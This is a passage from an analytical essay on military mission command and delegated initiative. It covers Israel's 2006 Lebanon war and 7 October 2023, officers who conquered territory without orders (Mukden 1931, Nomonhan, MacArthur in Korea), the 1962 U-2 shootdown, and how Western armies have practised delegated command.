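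Policing also moved decisions upwards. An arrest in a crowded town can become an international incident, so generals take an interest in it, and Avidor accepts that senior officers limit latitude in such operations. *"Swords of Iron" War* (2024), from the army's own research institute, the Dado Center, describes headquarters that are used to controlling small forces centrally and then have to move large ones at short notice. By March 2007 Gabi Siboni was complaining in *Command in the IDF* that command procedures had come to resemble paperwork in a civilian bureaucracy.

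Initiative persisted in the Israeli army. USIP's *The Israeli Military* reports that during the second uprising, which began in 2000, some lower-ranking officers bent the government's orders in their eagerness to deal aggressively with the Palestinians. *Cohesion during Military Operations* (2005), by Uzi Ben-Shalom, Zeev Lehrer and Eyal Ben-Ari, describes how combat forces in those years were assembled from companies that had never worked together, and how their members quickly learned to trust each other. These operations were short and close to base, however, so they gave lieutenants plenty of practice but gave brigade commanders almost none in moving a brigade.

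### Lebanon, 2006

On 12 July 2006 the Lebanese movement Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers in a raid across the border and killed others. Israel answered with air strikes and later with ground troops. Hezbollah kept firing rockets into northern Israel, about 4,000 in all, until a ceasefire on 14 August.

Some of the orders were hard to understand. An army institute under the retired brigadier general Shimon Naveh had taught senior officers a planning method called systemic operational design, which borrowed from architecture and French philosophy. A former student of Naveh's recalls on The Cove, an Australian army website, that many officers were puzzled by it and too embarrassed to ask. Doctrine issued that April added American ideas about striking an enemy's "consciousness" with precise fire. Yair found that the commander of the 91st Division had ordered a "swarmed, multi-dimensional,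 simultaneous attack" when he should have named an objective. Unclear orders do more harm under mission command than under detailed orders, because an officer who must choose his own method needs to know what he is supposed to achieve, while one with a timetable can follow it without knowing why.

At Bint Jbeil, a hilltop town and Hezbollah stronghold, senior officers described the task differently. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, an air force officer, wanted to attack the town for its symbolic value. Northern Command's chief of staff said that the troops had never meant to conquer it, only to "control" it from outside and raid chosen targets. On 26 July the troops entered by a route Hezbollah expected. The fighting there killed some 17 Israelis, and the troops withdrew a few days later. In an open letter that August, reservists of one paratroop brigade complained that their superiors had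 cancelled every mission they were given.

Division commanders mostly ran the battle from headquarters inside Israel, watching it on plasma screens. Halutz admitted afterwards that the screens might have changed the focus of command. Matan Vilnai, a former deputy chief of staff, said, "You can run McDonald's using plasma screens, not a battle". The screens also gave a poor picture because intelligence about Hezbollah's positions was missing, out of date or slow to reach the troops. Headquarters could therefore interfere without the knowledge that might have justified it, a mistake Samuels calls Restrictive Control. The army's head of manpower said that every casualty was reported to the chief of staff, and that a single casualty had stopped an entire battle.

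The army had also replaced its 1967 supply system with area depots under central control, and units in Lebanon ran short of food, water and ammunition. Hezbollah had spent six years hiding supplies near where its fighters would need them. Its decentralized command system stayed intact, although the Israelis tried many times to paralyse it.

### What the Winograd Commission found

The government appointed a commission under a retired judge, Eliyahu Winograd, and its final report blamed the army's failure above all on the high command and the ground forces (Winograd Commission, 2008). Field commanders had fought without clear orders from the top, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Soldiers fought bravely, in cause of a 'mistaken conception'*. Commanders had also lost faith in their superiors, and in some cases in their subordinates, according to Israel National News's summary of the findings.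 The U.S. Army lists mutual trust as a condition of mission command, so the army the commission described could not have practised it that summer, whatever its manuals recommended.

The commission considered the last operation, a push towards the Litani river days before the ceasefire, practically necessary, but found that the army had carried it out badly. Rebecca Anna Stoil reported in the *Jerusalem Post* that the commission criticized both the planning and the command structure. On 8 August Halutz had sent his deputy to oversee the head of Northern Command, as Elazar had sent Bar-Lev in 1973.

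### Which explanation fits 2006 best?

Shamir attributes the decline of optional control to changes in Israeli society and its relations with the army, the character of recent operations, poor military education and new technology. Kober gives a longer list of causes for the army's poor performance in the 2006 Lebanon war: policing, faith in air power, fear of casualties, poor generalship, central supply and weak politicians. He does not list loss of initiative as a separate cause.

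Neglected training explains much of what went wrong. Armoured and artillery units had hardly exercised for years, and three of the four divisions meant to occupy southern Lebanon at the end were reserve divisions far from ready. In the village of Debel, 110 reservists sheltered in one house, as soldiers did in the West Bank to escape rifle fire. Hezbollah hit the house with anti-tank missiles, killing nine and wounding 31. Greater latitude for their commander would not have helped, because he would have relied on the wrong experience. Yair's committee also found that commanders put their soldiers' lives ahead of the mission. That was partly their own judgement, so looser orders might have made them more cautious.

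The unclear aims mattered most for the outcome. Ministers spoke of breaking Hezbollah and stopping the rockets, but the short-range rockets could be stopped only by occupying the ground they came from, and neither Halutz nor the defence minister, Amir Peretz, recommended that until 8 August. No battalion commander could make up for calling out whole divisions four weeks late. The former Israeli official Chuck Freilich argues that in 1982, 2000 and 2006 Israel largely held the initiative and had time to think, yet most of its leaders and analysts believe it made the wrong decision each time. The politicians were not solely to blame. Shaul Mofaz, a minister and former chief of staff, testified that the cabinet had approved whatever the military recommended, with one notable exception over bombing Lebanese infrastructure.

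Loss of initiative probably made the ground fighting slower and bloodier than necessary, but a bolder army of the same quality, given the same late and vague tasks, would also have failed to stop the rockets. The army nevertheless declared mission command its preferred style in 2013. Avidor believes the army had practiced it all along, and that very few Israeli commanders will wait for instructions once a battle starts. The army's conduct in 2006 is evidence against his view, but it gained some support in 2023.

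### 7 October 2023

Hamas began its attack from Gaza at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October 2023. Thousands of attackers crossed a border guarded by 671 soldiers, according to Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. They killed some 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. The army has since completed 18 inquiries at General Staff level, Ynet reports, and began presenting the main findings to the public in early 2025.

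Army sources told The Jerusalem Post that Hamas had beaten the Gaza Division, which was responsible for the border, before seven o'clock. The division's commander did not recognize this, and for some time higher headquarters kept relying on him to report the situation and respond to it. An army that expects the officer on the spot to know best is at a disadvantage when his own headquarters is under attack.

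Ynet's *Inside IDF’s secret probes of the Oct. 7 massacre and its failures* reports that many commanders and soldiers went to the fighting of their own accord. One of them, a Colonel D, drove an armoured jeep full of grenades and explosives from his unit's base near Jerusalem to the village of Kfar Aza, which he knew from commanding a battalion there three years earlier. He had a resident with him. A helicopter squadron commander told Israeli television that he had phoned a friend in the paratroops to offer transport, and that his orders were to carry out the mission as he best understood it.

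These men saved lives, but nobody was directing them to where they were needed. Shoval (2025), in *Inside Oct. 7's fateful hours*, reports that forces got stuck in a bottleneck at the town of Sderot, and that local units gave a misleading picture of the fighting. Soldiers heading south on their own stopped at the first battle they came to or went to the ones they had heard about. Communities that could not get word out had to wait. At Be'eri, 13 soldiers and 13 armed residents faced more than 300 attackers almost alone for seven hours, according to The Times of Israel's *For first 7 hours, residents fought terrorists almost alone*. Some units that got in left again, which the army's inquiry judged a mistake by their commanders. Troops reached the village of Nir Oz only after the last attackers had gone. A headquarters with even a rough map of the attacks could have sent some of the forces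 at Sderot elsewhere.

The army was investigating itself, so some of this may change. Israel National News reported that the army disqualified the Operations Division's first inquiry and had it redone. That first inquiry is probably the basis for several of the published accounts of what headquarters did. An expert committee also reviewed the inquiries for the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir. He then ordered corrective steps, including raising the professional standard of headquarters staff and revising the doctrine for defending border regions so that a commander's authority better matches his responsibilities, according to Israel National News.

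## How has local initiative widened conflicts against a government's wishes?

The Israeli officers who drove towards Gaza without orders in October 2023 were defending their country from attack, as their government would have wanted. An officer who starts or enlarges a war on his own judgement takes a much greater risk. On a battlefield, a superior can usually limit the damage from a subordinate's mistake by sending reserves, pulling the unit back or, as Moltke did with Steinmetz, replacing the man. But a government whose troops have just captured a foreign city may be unable to give it back, especially if they captured it easily.

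An officer can often see whether an attack will succeed, but he is badly placed to judge whether his country can sustain the war, because that depends on its trade, its allies and the reactions of other powers.

### Why governments keep conquests they did not order

In *Inadvertent Expansion* (2024), the political scientist Nicholas Anderson studies conquests and annexations that people on the edge of a state or empire carried out without permission from the capital. He explains them much as economists explain other failures of delegation. People on the frontier have different aims from the capital because they face the local threat every day and are responsible for little else.

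Once a general has taken territory without approval, his government is under pressure to keep it because it has already paid for the conquest, the public and the opposition support the troops, and withdrawal looks weak. Suppose a province is worth 7 to a government and would cost 6 to conquer and 3 to govern. Ministers who were asked beforehand would refuse, because the total cost of 9 is more than 7. If a general conquers it without asking, the 6 has been spent, and they now compare 7 with 3. But keeping the province still risks sanctions or war with another power. If ministers put that risk at 5, keeping it costs 8, which is more than it is worth, and they should hand it back unless doing so would ruin them at home.

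Anderson found that the risk of provoking other powers usually decided whether a government kept territory seized without its authorization. In 1873 a French officer, François Garnier, seized Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, and Paris returned it for fear of how Germany and Britain would react. Ten years later Henri Rivière took it again, also without authorization. This time French leaders thought the risk was small and kept it, but they were wrong, and France had to fight China.

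Anderson compiled 258 successful acquisitions of territory by great powers between 1816 and 2014, counting only those that involved coercion, land that someone else lived on or claimed, and an intention to stay. He classed an acquisition as inadvertent if a primary source, or at least two secondary ones, indicated that no leader in the capital had authorized it beforehand. Of the 251 he could classify, 55 (22 per cent) were inadvertent, including 20 by Britain and 19 by France.

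That figure does not show how often unauthorized ventures succeeded, because Anderson left out the failures, which governments often disowned quietly and few historians recorded. He thinks the true share is higher than 22 per cent, since leaders had reasons to hide their loss of control. Many of the people responsible were traders, explorers or officials, so the count is only indirect evidence about soldiers trained to use initiative.

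Anderson found that expansion was significantly more likely to be inadvertent where the territory had no telegraph connection, even after allowing for the date and the territory's distance from the capital. No great power has gained territory inadvertently since 1932. Among all states, though, data by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggest that soldiers may have acted without civilian orders in about a fifth of attempted conquests since 1950.

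### The Kwantung Army at Mukden, 1931

The 1932 case is Japan's conquest of Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in which slow communications played no part. Japan held a railway there, guarded by the Kwantung Army, a force of about 10,400. Under the Japanese constitution the armed forces answered to the emperor, not the cabinet, and field staffs traditionally had the right to plan and conduct operations themselves. Two of the Kwantung Army's staff officers, Ishiwara Kanji and Itagaki Seishiro, wanted to take all of Manchuria. They planned a chain of operations in which each would set off the next, so that nobody could easily stop it once it began.

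Rumours of a plot reached Tokyo. In Anderson's account, the War Ministry sent a general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to prevent it, but an accomplice at headquarters warned Itagaki by cable. The conspirators brought the attack forward from 27 September to the 18th, the day Tatekawa arrived, and Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out. That night a lieutenant set off an explosion on the railway near Mukden. The army blamed Chinese soldiers and attacked their barracks, which housed up to 10,000 men. Their commander had ordered them not to resist, and the Japanese took the barracks with 24 casualties.

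The cabinet met at eight the next morning and decided to contain the fighting. By the time the war minister sent the order at six that evening, the Kwantung Army held Mukden and Changchun, the railway's northern terminus. On 21 September General Hayashi Senjuro sent troops over the border from Korea without the emperor's sanction, and the cabinet approved the expense afterwards. On 23 September the cabinet told the Kwantung Army to stay out of northern Manchuria, but the army went there in November.

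Ministers feared a Soviet attack and economic sanctions. Neither came, which made the officers look wiser. The officers' disobedience also reduced the diplomatic consequences of their actions, because foreign governments made allowances for Tokyo's loss of control. Alexander's *Japan Begins the March to Disaster* recounts that the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, did not hold Tokyo responsible for breaking its treaties, since the army had acted without authorization.

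The conquest was very popular at home, and ministers had reason to fear for their lives after ultranationalist officers planned a coup in October. The cabinet fell in December. The next prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, was more favourable to expansion but worried about discipline. He wrote to a senior officer in February 1932 that it might become customary for field officers to act together and for their superiors to approve everything afterwards, and in May young officers murdered him.

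Inukai's fear was reasonable, because the army rewarded the conspirators. Ishiwara received a decoration and early promotion, Itagaki rose to war minister, and Hayashi became prime minister in 1937. In 1936, when Ishiwara was on the General Staff in Tokyo, he flew to Manchuria to stop officers there from meddling in Inner Mongolia. One of them, Muto Akira, reportedly replied that they were only following Ishiwara's example.

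### Nomonhan, 1939

The Kwantung Army tried the same methods against the Soviet Union. Japan put the border between Manchuria and Mongolia, a Soviet ally, at the river Halha, while the Mongolians put it about twenty kilometres further east, near Nomonhan. In April 1939 Tsuji Masanobu, a major on the Kwantung Army's staff, drafted rules requiring local commanders to set the border themselves where it was unclear and to defend it. Tokyo did not object, and fighting began in May.

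In June 1939 the Kwantung Army's staff planned an air raid on a Soviet base inside Mongolia without telling Tokyo. The General Staff found out and sent an officer to dissuade them, so they launched the raid before he arrived. Ishiwara and Itagaki had likewise hurried their 1931 attack so that Tatekawa could not stop it. The General Staff forbade further raids but did not end the ground fighting. Itagaki, now war minister, is said to have argued that a matter involving a single division could be left to the army on the spot.

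This time the enemy fought back, and on 20 August Georgy Zhukov attacked with far more tanks and guns than the Japanese had thought possible, surrounding most of the Japanese 23rd Division. Japan lost more than 17,000 killed, wounded and missing by its own count. Soviet losses were over 25,000, according to figures published after the Cold War. The Kwantung Army wanted to attack again, but Tokyo ordered it to stop and agreed to a ceasefire in September. This fits Anderson's theory, since the government asserted itself once the danger from another great power was clear.

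Tokyo retired the Kwantung Army's commander and his chief of staff, but the careers of the officers who had driven the affair soon recovered. Tsuji helped plan the invasion of Malaya in 1941, and by then his colleague Hattori Takushiro headed the General Staff's operations section. But when Lieutenant Colonel Ioki withdrew the survivors of his surrounded unit from a hill without orders, his superiors pressed him to kill himself, and he did. A Japanese officer could reasonably conclude that he would be forgiven for attacking without orders but not for retreating without them.

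### MacArthur and the Yalu, 1950

General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, could justify his actions much more easily. After he defeated the North Korean invasion that September, Washington allowed him to cross the 38th parallel, the old border, but wanted to avoid provoking China and the Soviet Union. The table compares his instructions with his actions.

| Date (1950) | What Washington told him | What MacArthur did |
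|---|---|---|
| 27 September | Go north if no major Chinese or Soviet force has entered or threatened to. As a matter of policy, use only Korean ground troops near the borders | |
| 30 September | "Feel unhampered tactically and strategically" north of the parallel | |
| 9 October | If major Chinese units appear, continue as long as you judge success reasonably likely | |
| 17 October | | Let all his troops advance to a line within 40 miles of Manchuria, and only Koreans beyond it |
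| 24 October | Please explain the new order | Ordered all his forces to drive for the border at full speed |
| 6 November | Bomb the Korean ends of the Yalu bridges, after first telling him to wait | Had ordered the bombing without asking, then protested at the delay |
| 24 November | Consider stopping on high ground short of the river | Began his final offensive and rejected the suggestion |

Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, describes how MacArthur defended his October order. He argued that the Korean troops were too weak to take the border areas alone, that the September directive was only a policy and open to change, and that the message of 30 September had modified it. He also claimed that the president's party had discussed the whole subject with him at Wake Island on 15 October, but no one else there recorded any mention of it. The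 Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American services, let the order stand, though one of them later cited it as a violation.

MacArthur's military reason for sending American troops toward the Chinese and Soviet borders may well have been sound, but Washington had restricted their use there for political reasons, and he could have had an answer from Washington within a day. The Joint Chiefs made the limit easier to ignore by weakly wording it "as a matter of policy" and by only questioning him when he exceeded it.

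It is less clear that MacArthur widened the war. China had warned in early October that it would fight if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, and Washington had approved the crossing. Chinese troops were entering Korea before 24 October, so his order that day did not bring them in, though it did leave his forces strung out across the mountains in winter. Korean War Online reports that General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saw by 31 October that the Chinese intervention fitted none of the patterns they had planned for. The Joint Chiefs could have halted the advance then but did not.

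On 6 November 1950, the Joint Chiefs warned MacArthur that Moscow or Beijing might mistake the bombing of the Yalu bridges for an attack on Manchuria, which could enlarge the Korean War "to a most dangerous degree". They authorized it because he had told them that his troops were at risk. The Chinese attacked in strength on the night of 25 November and had taken Seoul by January. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 for publicly opposing the policy of limiting the war.

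### Lebanon, 1982

It is disputed whether the Israeli government lost control of its 1982 invasion of Lebanon. On 5 June the cabinet approved an operation to push the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) some 40 kilometres back from the border, beyond rocket range. The army was not to attack Syrian troops in Lebanon unless they attacked first. Three days later the prime minister, Menachem Begin, told parliament that the fighting would stop at the 40-kilometre line, but within about a week Israeli tanks were on the edge of Beirut. The army besieged the city until the PLO left in August, and Israeli troops stayed in southern Lebanon until 2000.

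Ariel Sharon, who had turned an approved patrol into a battle at the Mitla Pass in 1956, was now defence minister. He had long favoured a larger plan to drive the Syrians out as well and help a Christian ally to power, but the cabinet had declined to adopt it the previous December. The Israeli journalists Ze'ev Schiff and Ehud Ya'ari argued in *Israel's Lebanon War* (1984) that he carried it out anyway by misleading his colleagues. Sharon replied that the cabinet had met constantly and approved every stage. Others think Begin shared his aims and knew more than the other ministers. Sharon sued a journalist, Uzi Benziman, for writing that Begin knew Sharon had deceived him, and lost in 1997 and again on appeal. The courts were deciding whether Benziman could publish the claim, which is not quite the same as deciding what Begin knew.

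Sharon and his critics may both be right about the votes. On 9 June, for example, the ministers approved an air attack on Syrian missile batteries after hearing that Israeli troops would otherwise be exposed. The troops were exposed because the army had already sent them close to the Syrians. A minister who would have refused the whole plan in advance could sensibly agree to each step, for the same reason that governments keep conquests they would not have ordered. Sharon also gave the army its orders and brought its reports to the cabinet, so he was not a distant subordinate.

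### The U-2 over Cuba, 27 October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island and demanded their removal. General Issa Pliev, who commanded the Soviet forces there, had Moscow's approval to use air defences against an American attack. On 27 October Major Rudolf Anderson flew an unarmed U-2 reconnaissance aircraft over the island for more than an hour.

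Air & Space Forces Magazine describes regimental commanders pressing an air defence command post to let them shoot. The post's officers called Pliev's headquarters, where General Stepan Grechko was on duty. Grechko could not reach Pliev, and he and another general, Leonid Garbuz, decided to fire. Two missiles hit the aircraft at 21,000 metres and killed the pilot. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky (1962), reported to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they had shot the aircraft down to keep the photographs out of American hands.

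That was a good tactical reason, and the Cubans had begun firing at low-flying American aircraft that morning, so the generals could believe that war was starting. They did not know how close Moscow was to a settlement. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, a short message sent under code names on the afternoon of the 28th, Malinovsky rebuked Pliev very mildly, telling him that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement was emerging. He also told Pliev to dismantle the missiles.

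Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier in the week that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, the United States would bomb the missile site responsible. According to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that night that the military wanted to arm the aircraft and return fire. But the president had kept the decision to bomb for himself, and he waited. The shooting may have hastened the settlement by frightening both leaders, though the generals in the bunker could not have counted on that.

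### Rules of engagement and reserved decisions

Governments try to prevent such episodes with rules of engagement, which state when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. They also reserve certain decisions for themselves, whatever latitude they give in other matters. They can set such limits without knowing the local situation, as with the ceiling in the road model. In July 1950 the Joint Chiefs let MacArthur use whatever forces he had to blockade Korea, but told him to keep well clear of the neighbouring coast.

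After MacArthur's dismissal, his successor, Matthew Ridgway, received a consolidated directive that gave him a free hand in tactical operations, including guerrilla warfare and small landings behind the enemy, according to the text published by the State Department. Washington still forbade attacks on Rashin, a port close to the Soviet border. State Department documents show that his command asked for the ban to be lifted that summer and explained how aircraft could hit the port without crossing the border. Washington agreed, and bombers attacked on 25 August, but supplies had kept moving through Rashin during the delay. In September 1952 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1952) considered removing every restriction on the war except those on attacking the Soviet Union and on using atomic and chemical weapons.

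Limits on local initiative carry greater risks when the weapons are nuclear. The American scholar Peter Feaver describes an "always/never" dilemma, in which a government wants its weapons always to work when it orders their use and never to go off otherwise. From 1962 the United States fitted some of its weapons with locks that need a code from higher authority, but the weapons would be useless if an attack destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. President Eisenhower had dealt with that danger by giving some commanders advance authority to fire if an attack cut them off from Washington, which meant trusting an isolated officer's judgement during an attack.

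On the day of the U-2 incident, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine, B-59, which carried a nuclear torpedo and could not reach Moscow. A crew member later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a staff officer of equal rank, helped calm him. Arkhipov's own account places the danger after they surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to the submarine. The evidence does not establish the popular story that three officers voted and only Arkhipov was against. But both accounts credit the judgement of a man on the spot, acting without direction from Moscow.

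Superiors can also be wrong to restrain a subordinate. In January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, cabled New York that an informant had described hidden weapons and plans to kill Tutsis. He intended to seize the weapons within 36 hours. UN headquarters ruled that this went beyond his mandate and told him to inform the Rwandan president, whose supporters were involved. The genocide began in April and killed at least half a million people. Seizing one cache might not have prevented it, and UN officials feared that more peacekeepers would die, as they had in Somalia. Still, Dallaire knew more than his superiors about the danger to Tutsis, and he had asked before acting.

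At Pristina airport in June 1999, a superior pressed for action and his subordinate resisted. Some 200 Russian soldiers had driven into Kosovo and occupied the airport ahead of NATO's peacekeepers. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, feared that Moscow would fly in more and wanted the runway blocked. Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, the British commander on the ground, refused, telling Clark he would not start the Third World War for him. Every government that lends troops to NATO can veto how they are used, and London backed Jackson. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had meanwhile closed their airspace to Russian transport aircraft, and within days the Russians at the airport were short of food and water.

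## Have the armies that adopted mission command practised it?

The U.S. and British armies adopted mission command in the 1980s because they expected to fight a much larger Soviet army in Germany. *Transforming Command* (Shamir, 2011) describes how they studied the Wehrmacht for a way to offset Soviet numbers and concluded that its advantage had been the latitude it gave subordinates. They also needed that latitude for manoeuvre warfare, the doctrine they were then developing, which aims to beat an enemy by moving and deciding faster than he can respond. Their conclusion about the Wehrmacht was less certain than they thought, but the argument for latitude based on speed did not depend on it.

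### Three armies take up a German idea

Field points out in *Review Essay* that both armies had also had a shock. The Americans had lost in Vietnam, and the British had won in the Falklands in 1982 only after hard fighting. At Goose Green, Lieutenant Colonel Herbert Jones held his company commanders to a six-phase plan until Argentine fire killed him. Major Chris Keeble, who took over, gave them more freedom. Samuels treats Keeble as an exception in an army that generally preferred tight control.

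American reformers disagreed about what to learn from the Germans. *Mission Command and Multi-Domain Battle Don't Mix* (Crane, 2017) reports that William DePuy, who ran the Army's new Training and Doctrine Command in the 1970s, most admired German commanders for talking to their units constantly and leading actively on the battlefield. In a 1986 interview he called much of the talk about subordinates' freedom "absolute non-stop rubbish", though he accepted that initiative was essential once a plan had failed and communications were down. AirLand Battle, the doctrine that emerged in the early 1980s, called for both initiative and synchronization, so a commander could emphasize either and still follow it.

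British generals had more to unlearn, because their corps in West Germany had spent years planning its part in NATO's defence in detail. In the 1970s and 1980s NATO's corps stood side by side there, each with its own strip to defend. According to *Brits on a Mission*, a 2025 article in the Australian army's journal, the British corps's commanders did not want battalion commanders to leave the plan whenever they thought they knew better. General Nigel Bagnall, who commanded the corps in the early 1980s, argued that defence alone could produce only a stalemate, which NATO would then have to break by threatening or using nuclear weapons. He wanted officers who would see a chance to attack and take it.

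The British Army argued about mission command from roughly 1985 to 1995. The argument ended largely because the opponents retired, while officers who joined in the 1990s had never learned anything else. Australia borrowed the idea in the same decade from American and British advocates, but according to The Forge, the Australian Army has only partially embraced it.

### Shamir's two gaps

Shamir argues that an army changes a borrowed idea twice. It first rewrites the idea to suit its own habits, which he calls the interpretation gap. It then departs from its own version in operations, which he calls the praxis gap, because of how it trains, educates and posts its people and outside pressures such as politics.

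In the American version, AirLand Battle tied initiative to synchronization, which the elder Moltke had not demanded in 1869. Crane found another change at the Army War College, where he taught. When he asked students to define mission command, they usually described a system in which they could do as they liked within loose guidance while their own subordinates did exactly what they were told.

Shamir compared the three armies' traditions of command, their doctrine, and their recent operations. His evidence is better on adoption than on practice. Field complains that the analysis largely trails off in the 1990s and that Shamir tests mission command against twenty years of fighting in about 25 pages. Shamir also judges the armies against the Prussian and German experience, but Sigg later found that German units in contact with the enemy seldom acted without consulting a superior. The modern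 armies may therefore fall short partly because they are being compared with an ideal that the Germans themselves met only some of the time.

### What observers saw

Jim Storr, the British writer who studied the speed of decisions, gives the most detailed account of how Western headquarters worked. Around 2000 he spent a year examining command posts in Canada, Corsica, Germany and Spain for a defence research agency, and he continued to observe them informally afterwards. In *Ten Years Observing Command And Control* (Storr, 2015), he reports that many headquarters had more than doubled in size since about 2003, and that their orders had become too long and wordy to be compatible with mission command.

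One of his examples is a community project in Baghdad. The corps headquarters there needed six days to organize the briefings required for a brigadier general's signature. On the fifth day someone noticed that a militia was already doing the same thing, and the staff dropped the plan. In Afghanistan, the chief planner of one coalition headquarters issued up to ten short orders a day. Only about one in fifteen changed anything on the ground, even the task of a single infantry section of about eight soldiers. At ten orders a day, that is roughly one change every day and a half.

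Storr thinks the British army drew the wrong lesson from the invasion of Iraq in 2003. One brigade headquarters had performed notably badly, partly because the army had enlarged it for the war without training it properly. The army decided that the headquarters had been too small and enlarged all of its headquarters.

Storr did not sample headquarters systematically or measure how much latitude subordinates had, and he writes as a critic arguing for his own remedy. But American generals have admitted much the same. Milley said as chief of staff that the Army preached mission command but did not always practise it in its daily work. In 2019 General Stephen Townsend, then head of the training command that DePuy had once led, acknowledged in a U.S. Army announcement that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Generals have little reason to invent such a failing, though neither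 man said how widespread it was.

Armies have sometimes done what they taught. During the advance on Baghdad in 2003, Major General Buford Blount tried to run the 3rd Infantry Division by mission command. He later said he had stayed 24 hours ahead of his superiors' orders and their picture of the battle, according to The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*. On 7 April Colonel David Perkins led one of Blount's brigades into the centre of the city, on what the corps commander had understood to be a raid, and asked to stay. His superiors agreed, and Baghdad fell within days.

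In 2024 the British Army published the Centre for Army Leadership's *Mission Command and Leadership on Operations Since 1991*, in which officers and a sergeant describe operations from the Gulf War to the evacuation of Kabul. The foreword presents the accounts as showing why mission command is fundamental to winning. A collection compiled for that purpose can show that some British commanders practised mission command, but not how many didn't.

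### What pulls decisions upward

Commanders used new technology to supervise small units long before live video. In Vietnam, several American colonels and generals would circle in helicopters above a single fight, a habit that General Bruce Palmer deplored. Radio, satellite links and drones have since let generals and ministers supervise a fight from another continent. They can follow only one or two fights at a time, so in a large war most units are not supervised this way. In a peacekeeping mission or a counterinsurgency, there may be only one shooting that day, and everyone up the chain of command follows it.

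The superior who watches also has more to fear. If the patrol loses men or kills civilians, journalists and politicians will ask who approved it. A commander may also be criminally liable if he should have known about his soldiers' war crimes and failed to stop them. In *Mission Command and Command Responsibility*, O'Neill, a British military police major, sees tension between that liability and the duty to delegate. A worried commander may write longer orders and demand more reports. He may also write vaguely on purpose, so that nobody can say he ordered what went wrong. Vague orders may look like latitude, but they don't help a subordinate who cannot tell what his superior wants.

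Trust could offset some of this, but it takes time, and armies move their officers often. If a battalion commander serves two years and his company commanders change every eighteen months, he will know none of them for more than eighteen months and may have to send some into a fight after only a few weeks. The Strategy Bridge's article attributes this turnover to the American personnel system, which it says also rewards officers who wait for orders and avoid giving their superiors unwelcome news.

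Junior officers spend much of their time in barracks complying with requirements that others have set. Leonard Wong of the U.S. Army War College reported in 2002 that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Officers therefore had to choose what to skip, and in 2015 Wong and his colleague Stephen Gerras found that they routinely reported having done all of it. In his announcement, Townsend also blamed mandatory training for taking away junior leaders' chances to lead. The false reports seem at least as harmful, because a superior who knows that his subordinates sign for things they haven't done has good reason to check on them in war.

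Large staffs also write long orders simply because they have the means to. Storr remembers that in the 1980s many headquarters had no photocopier, and in the Falklands the land forces sent messages in Morse code, so staff officers had to decide what their subordinates needed. Now they paste in the higher headquarters' text and add their own. If a division, a brigade and a battalion each write ten pages and forward everything they receive, the company commander gets thirty pages, whereas the order for the Allied landing in Normandy was about a dozen pages long.

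A bigger staff also takes longer to reach agreement. Doubling a staff from twenty people to forty roughly quadruples the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other, from 190 to 780. According to The Strategy Bridge, the planning cycle for air operations took 72 to 96 hours in the wars of 1991 and 1999, compared with 24 in Vietnam. Some of the difference arose because the later campaigns had to coordinate aircraft from more countries.

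Training can have the same effect. According to The Forge, Australian staff courses once taught officers to find the single essential task in an order, but students now compile long lists of essential, specified and implied tasks, and assume that a longer list is better. The Strategy Bridge article criticises American combat training centres for drilling units in fixed techniques whatever the conditions. In Grounded Curiosity's *Understanding Mission Command*, a junior leader in the Australian army reports that few of his peers can explain the idea much beyond saying that the commander decides what to do and the subordinate decides how.

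Tom, a British officer who served in Iraq and Afghanistan, objects to his army's current wording of the principle, which gives subordinates an absolute responsibility to act on the commander's intent. He thinks this puts the burden on the wrong person, since only the commander can delegate. He is right about most of the pressures described here, because they act on the superior. A lieutenant cannot shorten the orders he receives or make his colonel stop watching the screen.

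### The case for closer control

Charles Krulak, a U.S. Marine general, popularized the phrase "strategic corporal" in 1999 for a junior leader whose decision on a street corner can affect a whole campaign. He concluded that armies should train corporals better and trust them. One could as easily conclude that such decisions should be made by someone more senior.

The Kunduz air strike strongly supports that second view. On 4 September 2009 Georg Klein, a German colonel in northern Afghanistan, learned that the Taliban had seized two fuel tankers, which were stuck in a riverbed near his base. He asked American aircraft to bomb them. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, had restricted air strikes two months before, but Klein told the pilots that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which was untrue. The pilots offered to fly low first to scatter the crowd, and he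 declined. The bombs killed about a hundred people, many of them civilians. Germany's most senior general and a cabinet minister lost their posts over the government's statements about the strike.

McChrystal's restrictions nevertheless seem to have done some good. The United Nations counted 28 per cent fewer civilian deaths caused by Afghan government and international forces in 2009 than in 2008, although the war was intensifying. His rule limited one dangerous option and left commanders most of their other choices, so it was closer to a control measure than to a detailed order. The Strategy Bridge's article lists such rules, which sent requests for supporting fire through several layers of command, among the failures of centralized control. The delay endangered soldiers under fire, but the article gives no estimate of how often it proved fatal.

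Delegation can also go badly wrong when superiors take it to mean that they need not check on their units. Grounded Curiosity repeats a common Australian opinion that only the special forces practise mission command well. In November 2020 an official inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton found credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. It placed most of the blame on patrol commanders, typically corporals and sergeants, and concluded that senior officers had not known. No commander's intent covered those killings, so they do not count against mission command as armies define it.

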